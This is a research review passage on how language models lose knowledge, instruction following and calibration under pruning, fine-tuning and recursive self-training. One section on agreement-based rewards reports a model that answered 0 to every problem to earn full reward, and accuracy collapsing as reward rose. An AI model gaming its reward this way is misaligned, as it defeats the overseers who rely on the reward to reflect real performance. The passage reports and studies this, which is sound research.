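### Evidence that instruction following fails first

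Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, found the opposite order in the same Llama model. They removed the attention heads and feed-forward units that the model could best do without, as estimated from sample text. With 30% pruned, the score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model had largely stopped producing JSON that fitted a requested schema. Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests declined roughly in a straight line and was still more than half its original level at 50% pruning. Grammar and text prediction declined last.

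If this order is right, the model stops following the required format before it loses facts, and there is no confidently wrong phase. Salim and colleagues argue that much of the apparent loss of ability is a failure to respond properly to the prompt. To test this, they used a program to detect repetitive text in the model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The share of repetitive answers rose from 0.3% in the intact model to 27% at 50% pruning.

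The same figures are evidence of well-formed errors, though. Repetitive answers made up 30% of the failures, so about 90% of all answers failed and about 63% were wrong without being repetitive. Even in this heavily damaged model, non-repetitive errors were more than twice as common as obvious loops. The program detects only repetition, so it can miss other nonsense, and solving arithmetic problems isn't the same as recalling facts.

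One published sample falls between these categories. Asked for Trent's age, the intact model worked out 32. The pruned model wrote a long sum that kept adding 3, stated that the result was 9, and gave 9 after the usual final-answer marker. A person would notice the loop at once, but software that reads only the number after the marker would receive a normal-looking wrong answer.

*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025) reported yet another order of failure. Martra removed units from the feed-forward layers of two small Llama 3.2 models without instruction tuning. In the 3B model, 10% pruning lowered MMLU from 56.1% to 43.3%, while IFEval rose from 9.4% to 13.1%. The 1B model showed the same pattern, but its instruction-tuned version did not.

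| Llama 3.2 1B | Units removed | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 31.1% | 10.4% |
| Base | 40% | 26.9% | 15.2% |
| Base | 60% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | 0% | 45.6% | 36.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 40% | 26.1% | 14.6% |
| Instruction-tuned | 60% | 24.6% | 13.7% |

The increases are weak evidence that instruction following is robust. Both base models failed about nine out of ten IFEval prompts before pruning, so they had little of this ability to lose. Some instructions, such as avoiding commas, are also easy to satisfy by accident, so a change in writing style could raise the score even if the model understood the request no better.

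The tuned model lost 22.7 points on IFEval and ended at the same score as the pruned base model. Martra concludes that pruning removed what instruction tuning had added. But the MMLU score was near chance (25%) at both pruning levels in the table, so the model had lost knowledge too. Finding out which ability failed first would require results for this model at 5%, 10% and 20% pruning.

Martra's results also contain an indirect sign of falling confidence. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the base 1B model gave more probability to true answers relative to false ones as pruning increased, raising its score on that measure from 0.377 to 0.466. The share of questions on which its top choice was right barely changed (0.234 to 0.238). Martra attributes the rise in the first score to pruning flattening the probabilities, which happens to increase that score. If so, the pruned model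 became less certain as it lost knowledge, which doesn't fit the confidently wrong phase.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from multiple-choice scores. Most of the knowledge tests that Salim and colleagues used are multiple choice, usually with two or four options, so a model that had forgotten everything could keep close to half its original accuracy by guessing. Guessing helps much less on IFEval, although badly damaged models still pass some prompts.

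Correcting for this reverses the order in the runs for which they published exact numbers. In these runs, they pruned with a sample of books and tested MMLU together with ARC, a set of school science questions. The percentages in brackets are the share of each ability left after subtracting 25 points for guessing on MMLU and ARC.

| Pruned | MMLU and ARC | IFEval | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
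| 0% | 54.5% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| 10% | 50.5% (86%) | 70.2% (92%) | 18.7% (26%) |
| 20% | 43.1% (61%) | 64.2% (84%) | 7.7% (11%) |
| 30% | 36.8% (40%) | 53.2% (70%) | 4.2% (6%) |
| 50% | 28.3% (11%) | 28.1% (37%) | 1.5% (2%) |

Knowledge fell faster than instruction following at every pruning level. Martra's most heavily pruned models still passed about 14% of IFEval prompts, so a fair comparison might subtract some points there too. If 15 points were subtracted, 62% of the IFEval ability would remain at 30% pruning, compared with 40% for knowledge. This doesn't overturn the steeper fall to 0.41 in the separate test of Llama 3.1 8B, because Salim and colleagues give no exact knowledge scores for that test. But it means their general claim depends heavily on how one treats guessing.

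The broadest comparison, *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), has the same problem. It tested seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets and concludes that compression largely preserves factual recall, while reasoning, instruction following and performance in other languages decline more. Its tests of "factual recall" are multiple choice, so they measure recognition, and the scores aren't corrected for guessing. The table below uses its figures to show the share of the intact model's score that remained on MMLU, after correcting for guessing, and on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following.

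| Compression | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B: IFBench | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 100% | 89% | 98% | 91% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 64% | 88% | 89% | 69% |
| Wanda, 50% | 43% | 73% | 90% | 84% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 9% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 7% | 44% | 63% | 71% |

All four pruned versions of Llama lost more knowledge than instruction following. Qwen lost less knowledge than instruction following with unstructured pruning, but more with the 2:4 pattern. Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. The scores are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, on which a score of 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, or almost a tenth of the score, so the losses of 9–11% under quantization could be noise.

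The quantization row also shows why the kind of question matters. Llama scored 61.4% on MMLU both before and after 4-bit GPTQ. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the same model lost 22% of its right answers to open questions under the same method. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the MMLU score reflects both lost and new right answers, while the 22% counts only the lost ones. Still, a developer who looked only at MMLU would see no sign that so many individual answers had changed. Wen and colleagues found with the Azores question that a pruned model can pick the right date from a list but fail to give it unaided.

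Multiple-choice tests also hide failures of form, because testing software usually compares the probabilities of the listed options and the model doesn't have to write a sentence. IFEval and arithmetic problems require a whole response, in which one early mistake can spoil the rest. A difference in scores between the two kinds of test may therefore partly reflect the difference between choosing an answer and writing one. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem because their models wrote short answers both with and without a passage, and the models' recall of facts failed first.

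The difference between base and tuned models may also matter. Jin and colleagues gave their model a solved example to follow. Salim and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned model a request with no example on IFEval, so it had to rely on habits learned in tuning. Pruning might damage these habits but not the ability to copy an example. Researchers could test this by giving the same pruned models the same questions with an example, with an instruction and with both.

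The pruning method can affect the result more than the amount of pruning does. Martra scored each feed-forward unit by the range of its incoming weights and removed the units with the lowest scores. At 10% pruning, perplexity on a test of predicting a passage's last word rose from 5.4 to 17.9. Three other simple ways of ranking the units removed the same number but raised perplexity to between 407 and 1,523, at which point the model has lost all its abilities at once.

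The choice of sample text has a similarly large effect. When Salim and colleagues used books to choose what to remove, 10% pruning reduced arithmetic accuracy from 72.3% to 18.7%. When they used arithmetic problems instead, accuracy fell only to 70.8%. Von Rad and colleagues likewise raised a pruned Llama's arithmetic score from 36.9% to 55% by using reasoning problems instead of general web text. So an ability can fail first because the sample text didn't exercise it. Common samples of web text and books contain plenty of prose and facts but few instructions, which could make instruction following look more fragile than it is.

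Developers often retrain a pruned model briefly to repair it, which can improve instruction following without restoring knowledge. Salim and colleagues removed half of the prunable components, using arithmetic problems as the sample text, and then trained the model on general instructions with a larger model as its teacher. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 30.9% to 40.3%. Knowledge on MMLU and ARC stayed just above chance, at 29.5% before and 28.8% after, and arithmetic fell from 19.6% to 17.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and instruction following didn't improve when the sample text for pruning came from books.

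## Fine-tuning experiments: facts erased or facts not produced

Pruning removes weights, but fine-tuning only adjusts them, so a fact that a fine-tuned model stops producing may still be stored in its weights. Suppose a model used to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but after fine-tuning its answer is marked wrong. The fact is erased if the weights no longer hold it, inaccessible if they hold it but the question no longer brings it out, and misexpressed if the model gives it in a form that the grader rejects. A plain accuracy score counts all three as the same error.

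### Right answers in the wrong form

In *Knowing but Not Saying*, misexpressed facts explain most of a large drop in accuracy. The team fine-tuned three models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, using training answers that gave the correct option and an explanation, and then tested the models' general knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B's score on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 65.03% to 43.95%. Its score on the non-medical part of MMLU, which is multiple choice, rose slightly, from 64.82% to 65.51%.

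These scores suggest that the model lost recall before recognition, but the two tests covered different facts. The team therefore tested the same facts with both open and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The model also ranked the first token of the right answer highest almost as often as before.

The scoring method is the likely explanation. TriviaQA's exact-match score gives credit only if the whole response, after minor clean-up, matches an accepted answer. The team classified 300 responses that had been right before fine-tuning and were counted as wrong afterwards, and found that 77.3% were format or verbosity mismatches. In one published example, the model gave the right word first and then added an explanation, much as its medical training had taught it to do.

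With four solved examples in the prompt, the model answered 270 of the 300 questions (90%) correctly. Only 232 of its earlier failures had been mismatches of format or length, so it also got at least 38 of the other 68 right. Some of those 68 were valid answers that exact match had rejected for other reasons, but some named the wrong person or place, so the examples may also have helped the model recover a few inaccessible facts.

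The model mostly kept its facts but lost the short-answer format, which is the reverse of the confidently wrong phase. A strict grader counted the format failures as lost knowledge. If the 300 responses are typical and few answers changed from wrong to right, format failures explain all but about 5 of the 21 points lost on TriviaQA. The result resembles the pruning experiment by Salim and colleagues, in which instruction following declined early.

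Format doesn't explain everything, though. TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, compares the probabilities of answers supplied by the researchers, so it doesn't penalize long-winded answers. Qwen2.5-7B's score on it still fell from 64.75 to 49.03 after the same medical training.

The team calls the gap between recognizing a fact and producing it "factual access failure", a term that covers both inaccessible and misexpressed facts. Their remedy, recall-anchored distillation, gives the model a second task during medical training. The model also reads 10,000 passages of encyclopedia-style text, and training penalizes it for predicting their continuations differently from the original model:

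loss = medical loss + 1.5 × average of min( KL(new ‖ original), 5 )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The cap of 5 keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating. The team removed passages containing questions or answers from the two recall tests, TriviaQA and PopQA, so the model couldn't relearn those answers.

| Llama-3.1-8B | MedMCQA | TriviaQA | PopQA |
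|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.14 | 65.03 | 19.30 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.43 | 43.95 | 11.60 |
| Fine-tuning plus ordinary training on the passages | 59.53 | 32.87 | 3.40 |
| Recall-anchored distillation | 60.05 | 51.62 | 15.20 |

The method recovered about a third of the loss on TriviaQA and almost half on PopQA. Ordinary training on the same passages made both scores worse, so the benefit came from staying close to the original model's predictions. But these are exact-match scores again, so part of the improvement may come from shorter answers.

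### False answers in the right form

Other experiments use the same short question-and-answer format in training and testing, which rules out a change of format. In the best-known early example, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question with ten different prompts. If its most probable answer was right every time, they classed the fact as highly known. If it never gave the right answer, even with repeated sampling, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

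The model learned unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm until it had learned them. A model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions when the team stopped training at the best point, typically after 5–10 passes through the data. After 50 passes, it answered 55.8%. A model trained equally long on highly known facts scored 98.4%, so long training alone didn't cause the drop.

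Across all mixtures, a simple formula predicted overall accuracy well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned to answer in training, each divided by the size of the training set. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned all of both.

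Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people to study why fine-tuning on new facts leads to factual errors. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B these people's birth years, death years, majors and universities. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about some of them, and in each run they replaced all the facts of one type, such as majors, with facts about people who were not in the earlier training. The model's accuracy on the facts of that type it had already learned fell by more than half. The team reports finding no correct answers in the wrong format, so formatting does not explain the drop.

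The damaged models attended less to the person's name as they began to produce the answer. A model that attends too little to the name but follows the rest of the question should still name a university when asked for one, but perhaps the wrong one, which would be a typical error of the confidently wrong phase. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored attention to names and much of the accuracy. The test facts weren't among those added, so the model can't have relearned them and must still have held many of them.

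Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that how far accuracy on known facts falls depends on what the new facts resemble. In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and fell to 78% as it learned 8,000 unknown facts. They then taught it that invented places were in real countries. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In two other versions, they replaced one or two tokens of each city-like name with random ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 new places.

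| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new places, the loss was 39 points for city-like names and at most 4 for random identifiers. If the model had simply run out of room, both kinds of name should have displaced old facts. Kaplan and colleagues propose that the model stores each fact as a link from a subject to an answer, and that similar subjects share part of the link. Learning a new fact then changes the score of a possible answer to an old question by

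learning rate × push towards that answer × overlap between the new subject and the old one

After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model also gives Greece a higher score when asked which country Milan is in. An old fact is safest if its answer had a wide lead over the alternatives. If Greece now scores higher than Italy, the model gives a false answer that still has the right form, because it names a country.

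Kaplan and colleagues reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points by keeping the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version, a method similar to recall-anchored distillation. Updating only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. The team leaves open whether ordinary fine-tuning erases old facts or only disrupts their recall.

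In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match biological terms with their codes in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing genes. The code for "nucleus", for example, is GO:0005634. A wrong code looks just like a right one, so a biologist would have to look it up to tell.

Before fine-tuning, the model produced the correct answer for 43 of the tested codes, but it got 24 of those wrong at least once over the 20 rounds. In any round, a code that was still right was about a tenth as likely to fail if it was in the training set as if it had been left out (hazard ratio 0.10). The 95% confidence interval, 0.03 to 0.32, is wide because the sample is so small. How often a term or code appeared in the medical literature had no clear effect, but a sample of 43 codes could easily be too small to detect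 one. The study also counted a code as lost after a single wrong answer, even if the model later got it right again, so its results can't distinguish erasure from a temporary loss of access.

### Facts that come back

A direct test for erasure is to retrain the damaged model on other facts and see whether the missing ones return. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran this test on a model they had trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. After the model had learned to answer questions about these people, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

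They then retrained copies of the damaged model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. The copy from step 150 scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the model must have held nearly all the tested facts throughout. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. If anything, the scoring understates the recovery, because the retrained copies' answers had to be entirely correct, while only the first token of the damaged model's answers had to be correct.

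Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation for how a model can lose access to facts so quickly. For example, a model might learn that someone comes from Boston and then be trained on data about other people, whose hometowns are all cities the old data never used, such as Munich. The quickest way to improve on the new data is to raise the new cities' scores for every question about hometowns, whoever it's about. If Boston started with a score of 8 and Munich with 3, raising Munich's score by 10 gives it 13. Between these two answers, Munich now has a probability of 99%. But Boston still has a higher score than the other old cities, so undoing the shift would restore the right answer.

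According to this account, the shift shrinks once the model has to learn which new person comes from which new city, because favoring all the new cities no longer helps. Some old answers then return without any retraining on old facts. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts accumulate and cause lasting damage. Palit and colleagues saw this sequence in a small model trained on invented biographies. When they subtracted the part of the score change that all the old facts shared, the early collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

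They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They removed the single direction of largest change from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the missing facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Without this intervention, the old facts partly returned when the model was learning random facts about invented people. They did not return when it was learning who made various real products, perhaps because the type of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the shift stays useful. In that case, a model can keep giving wrong answers for as long as training continues, even though it still holds most of the right ones.

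A shift of this kind makes a wrong answer likely to be of the right type, but it doesn't determine how confident the model will be. If training made a hundred new cities equally likely, none of them could have a probability above 1%. For the model to be highly confident in one false answer, a few new answers must dominate the training data, or something else must favor one of them.

Fine-tuning can make a model stop using knowledge long before it erases that knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sentences that used the missing rules, but they could still interpret such sentences for much longer. The time until they stopped producing them was inversely proportional to the learning rate,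 and the time until they could no longer interpret them was inversely proportional to its square. With a learning rate 10 times smaller, a model would therefore take 10 times as long to stop using a rule and 100 times as long to forget it. The team found a similar pattern in a bilingual model fine-tuned on one language. Neither experiment tested facts about the world.

### Writing facts into a model one at a time

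Developers may want to update a model repeatedly as the world changes. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In some runs they repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats, and in others they used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

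After learning the twentieth fact, models that had learned from repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, and models that had learned from varied examples correctly answered 46%. A second experiment varied the training for an early fact separately from the training for the ten that followed. Accuracy on the early fact was 44–48% when the model learned the later facts from varied examples and 8–9% when it learned them from repeated statements. How the model had learned the early fact made no clear difference.

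In 54 cases from the runs with repeated statements, a model failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the statement of the fact had kept 69% of the log-probability it gained when the model learned the fact. O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as lost access, though they acknowledge the evidence is indirect.

Keeping 69% of the gain in log-probability can still mean a large drop in probability, because the scale is logarithmic. If learning a fact raised the log-probability of its statement from −40 to −10, keeping 69% of that gain would leave it at −19.3, making the statement about 11,000 times less probable than it was just after training. Some of the remaining gain may come from the style of the statements, which training on later facts would keep reinforcing. Measuring the log-probability of invented statements that the model had never trained on would show how much.

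The wrong answers are stronger evidence of interference. In the same 54 cases, the models gave 327 wrong responses, and 225 of them (68.8%) contained content from a fact learned later. (According to the main text, these responses gave the newest fact, but the appendix, which has the full count, includes any later one.) Fine-tuning can produce assured false answers in this way, because the model gives something else it has learned instead of declining to answer or producing gibberish. The team didn't report how much probability the models assigned to these responses, or whether the responses would have seemed plausible to someone who didn't know the facts.

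The fine-tuning also damaged other abilities. In the models trained on varied examples, average accuracy on 100 general questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. These are not the models behind the 69% and the 68.8%. The questions combined school arithmetic, MMLU and tests of format, so we can't tell from the overall score which ability declined most. The models trained on varied examples could still use facts well when the team supplied them again in the prompt. They correctly answered 77.4% of questions about applying those facts or combining them with other knowledge.

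### What each test can separate

The table gives the result one would expect from each test if a fact is misexpressed, inaccessible or erased.

| Test | Misexpressed | Inaccessible | Erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads the answer | Contains the fact | False or missing | False or missing |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Usually right | Sometimes right | Right only by luck |
| Multiple choice | Usually right | Often right | Right by guessing or elimination |
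| Reasoning before the answer | May still be in the wrong form | Sometimes right | Occasionally right by inference |
| Retraining on other facts | Right | Usually right | Right only by luck |

Reading the answers takes the least effort of the tests and should come first, because it identifies the misexpressed facts. Separating inaccessible facts from erased ones is harder, since a right answer on another test can be a guess or an inference. Calderon and colleagues measured this problem for reasoning. When models built for reasoning could not directly answer a question about a fact they had encoded, reasoning recovered the fact in 40–65% of cases. But it also produced the right answer for 5–20% of the facts the models had not encoded.

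Failure on these tests is even harder to interpret. A fact that doesn't return with four examples might return with reasoning or retraining, so one failure doesn't prove the model has erased it. This is especially important for obscure facts, which theory predicts a model will lose first. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages in their sample but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. For the most-viewed pages, it had encoded 99.5% and could directly recall 84.6% of those. Much of this undamaged model's difficulty with obscure facts was therefore in recalling facts it had encoded.

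The retraining test by Zheng and colleagues gives the most convincing evidence that a fact has survived, if the retraining data gives no clue to the tested answers. It requires access to the weights and changes the model, so it's a tool for developers rather than users. The distinction matters to developers because an inaccessible fact may return after brief training on other material, while an erased one has to be taught again.

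The definition of the confidently wrong phase doesn't depend on this distinction, because it concerns the accuracy of the answers, not what remains in the weights. Only misexpressed answers have to be excluded, such as a rambling reply that contains the right name, because they don't mislead the reader. If a model says Milan is in Greece, the reader is equally misled whether the model has erased the right answer or merely failed to produce it. Rephrasing the question or asking the model to reason first might bring out an inaccessible fact, but a reader has little reason to try either unless they already doubt the answer.

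## What happens to calibration while a model degrades

A reader who can't recognize a false answer by its wording might still suspect it if the model gives it a low probability. Whether the probabilities remain useful in this way as the model degrades depends on how confidence changes relative to accuracy. The table gives invented figures for four possible patterns in a model that starts out calibrated.

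| Pattern | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC | Would a new temperature help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | Not needed |
| Confidence stays put as accuracy falls | 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Confidence rises at constant accuracy | 80% | 0.95 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Both fall together | 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 | Not needed |
| The ranking of answers breaks down | 60% | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |

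When a real model is in the confidently wrong phase, its confidence can also stop being higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so a user can't use it to pick out the wrong answers.

### The starting point

Most chatbots are overconfident even before they degrade. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the tuned ones. It rose to 0.220 when the tuned models received the questions in the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's. The paper reports these increases as 13.1% and 2.74%, but they are percentage points. Instruction tuning tripled the error. It also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, so calibration can get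 worse while a model gets better at answering.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE and Brier scores cover all four options of each question, but their figures for Gemma 3 4B don't fit that description. The tuned model answered 58.14% of the questions correctly with the chat template, so a Brier score averaged over all four options could be at most about 0.32, yet they report 0.4161. The figures fit scores calculated on the chosen answer alone, with the model almost fully confident nearly every time. Gemma 3 1B, from the same family, may also have been overconfident before Keisha and colleagues trained it.

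The chat format also causes what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call "ownership bias". They showed models the same answer either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher for the model's own reply by 0.158 to 0.268 on average, depending on how they asked. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining, but it doesn't change the probability the model assigned to the answer when producing it.

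*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) offers an explanation for why instruction tuning harms calibration. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning push a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training data. If 70% of similar examples have answer A, the best probability for A is 0.7. Reward training instead keeps raising A's probability, without stopping at 0.7, if A earns even slightly more reward than another answer, B.

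Further training doesn't always harm calibration. In Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reward training, supervised fine-tuning on seven tasks lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Training it on the same data with GRPO, which uses rewards, or DPO, which uses preferences, made its confidence less reliable. The improvement from supervised fine-tuning might not extend to other subjects, because the training data covered the tasks in the test, including questions about whether the model's own answers were correct.

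Supervised fine-tuning can make a model more confident, but no more accurate, on material outside the tuning data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three models on instructions in widely used languages and tested them in dozens of others. Confidence rose in Yoruba, which wasn't in the tuning data, but accuracy did not.

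The size of the effect varied widely. Across the 42 languages of one exam, tuning on the OpenHermes dataset raised Gemma 2 2B's ECE from 0.051 to 0.317, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 0.023 to 0.071. Label smoothing, in which the training target gives the right token slightly less than full probability and divides the rest among the other tokens, prevented most of the increase. With it, Gemma's ECE was 0.044 and Llama's was 0.032, and neither model lost more than 0.2 points of accuracy.

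### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and colleagues tracked Qwen3-1.7B's confidence over five rounds of recursive fine-tuning. In each round, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions, and they fine-tuned it on its own answers. They ran the experiment with three random seeds and tested the models on 600 separate multiple-choice questions. They fitted a temperature to calibrate the intact model and kept that temperature for the later models.

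| | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, from a calibrated start | about 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of questions | 0.867 | 0.800 |

The change was mainly a rise in confidence at constant accuracy. The uncorrected expected calibration error (ECE) rose by only 0.015, so the team would have missed most of the change if they hadn't started from a calibrated model.

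The ranking also got worse among the answers the model was surest of. In the most confident fifth of the test, which is 120 questions, errors rose from 16 to 24. If a developer lets a model act alone only when it is very confident, 50% more mistakes would get through. AUROC barely changes because it weights every pair of right and wrong answers equally.

This result is imprecise because it comes from only 120 questions, and it varied by about 0.03 between seeds. The team's average precision score, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, is stronger evidence. It fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the 95% interval for the fall excluded zero in all three seeds.

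Accuracy held steady, so the experiment didn't produce a confidently wrong phase. But its test measured recognition, and in several pruning and fine-tuning experiments, models lost recall first. Qwen may therefore have become worse at answering open questions without any sign of it in these scores.

### Why training on one's own answers can leave confidence unchanged

One might expect any model that learns from its own answers to become surer of them. Sumit and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. Training on a sampled answer y pushes the weights in the direction that raises log p(y), and the model produces that answer with probability p(y). The average push is

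Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇ p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. The first step works because ∇ log p equals ∇p divided by p, and the last because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

An example with two possible answers shows how the pushes cancel. Suppose that A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.2. Training on A raises the log-odds of A, ln(p / (1 − p)), in proportion to 0.2. Training on B lowers them in proportion to 0.8. The model produces A four times as often, but each B pushes four times as hard:

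0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

This cancellation holds only on average, so chance can still shift the model's probabilities on individual questions, as in the toy model of drift. It also requires that the samples follow the model's probabilities exactly and that the model hasn't changed since it produced them. The loop in the experiment met neither condition.

Top-p sampling broke the sampling condition because it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. If one token has a probability of 0.96, the sampler always chooses it. The other tokens are never sampled, so their updates can't offset the increase in confidence, and a net push of 0.04 towards greater confidence remains. At the start, the top token had a probability of at least 0.95 in 73% of the steps. After five rounds, this rose to 90%, so truncation had a growing effect as the model's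 distribution became sharper.

The loop also trained the model on every answer twice. After the first pass, the model is no longer the one that produced the answer, so the second pass pushes it further towards whichever answer happened to come up. The table shows this effect for the example above, with a step size of 1. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures uncertainty and is zero when the model is certain.

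| | Probability of A if the model drew A | Probability of A if it drew B | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| After one pass | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.495 |
| After two passes | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.473 |

The second pass removes about four times as much entropy as the first. Sumit and colleagues found a similar difference when they varied one detail of the loop at a time and measured how much entropy remained in the model's own answers from one round to the next.

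| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling (the standard loop) | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half of the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

Two passes over half the answers involve as many updates as one pass over all of them, so the extra sharpening with two passes comes from repetition, not longer training. With both causes removed, entropy stayed flat, as expected from the argument, though the team ran each of the two exact-sampling versions with only one seed.

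The model trained with one pass and exact sampling ended up underconfident on the multiple-choice test, by 0.073, even though its entropy stayed flat. Its certainty about its own trivia answers had stayed the same while its certainty about other questions fell, so a developer can't monitor one by measuring the other.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some training methods, such as majority-vote training, sharpen a model by design. The model answers the same question many times and gets a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. In the example with two answers, A would almost always win a large vote. If the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the average push towards A is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, with nothing to cancel it. The push stays positive until A has all the probability. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that the most probable answer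 approaches probability 1, even if it is wrong.

A model can reach full agreement among its samples by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with this agreement as the reward. By step 846, the model was giving 0 as its final answer to every problem. On a question about a sugar solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then put 0 in the answer box and earned the full reward. The answer was in the right format and every sample agreed with it. In this case, someone reading the reasoning could have spotted the error, but a program that reads only the box would miss it.

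Agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions for a long time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, cites a run in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case, in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained on competition mathematics. Its answers soon agreed almost completely, and its accuracy stopped improving.

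Majority voting can also work for a while with poor labels. In one study described in *Checking the Checkers*, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly earn nothing. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the conditions under which training without labels works are unsettled. Most of these experiments use mathematics and science problems, so they are better evidence about confidence in wrong answers than about the loss of facts.

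### Recalibration and its limits

If damage has mostly changed a model's temperature, one new temperature setting per round should correct the change. Developers normally need fresh questions with known answers to find that setting. Sumit and colleagues adapted a method that needs labelled questions only once, to calibrate the original model. They recorded the calibrated model's average entropy, and after each round they chose the temperature that brought average entropy on the test questions back to that value, without using the answers.

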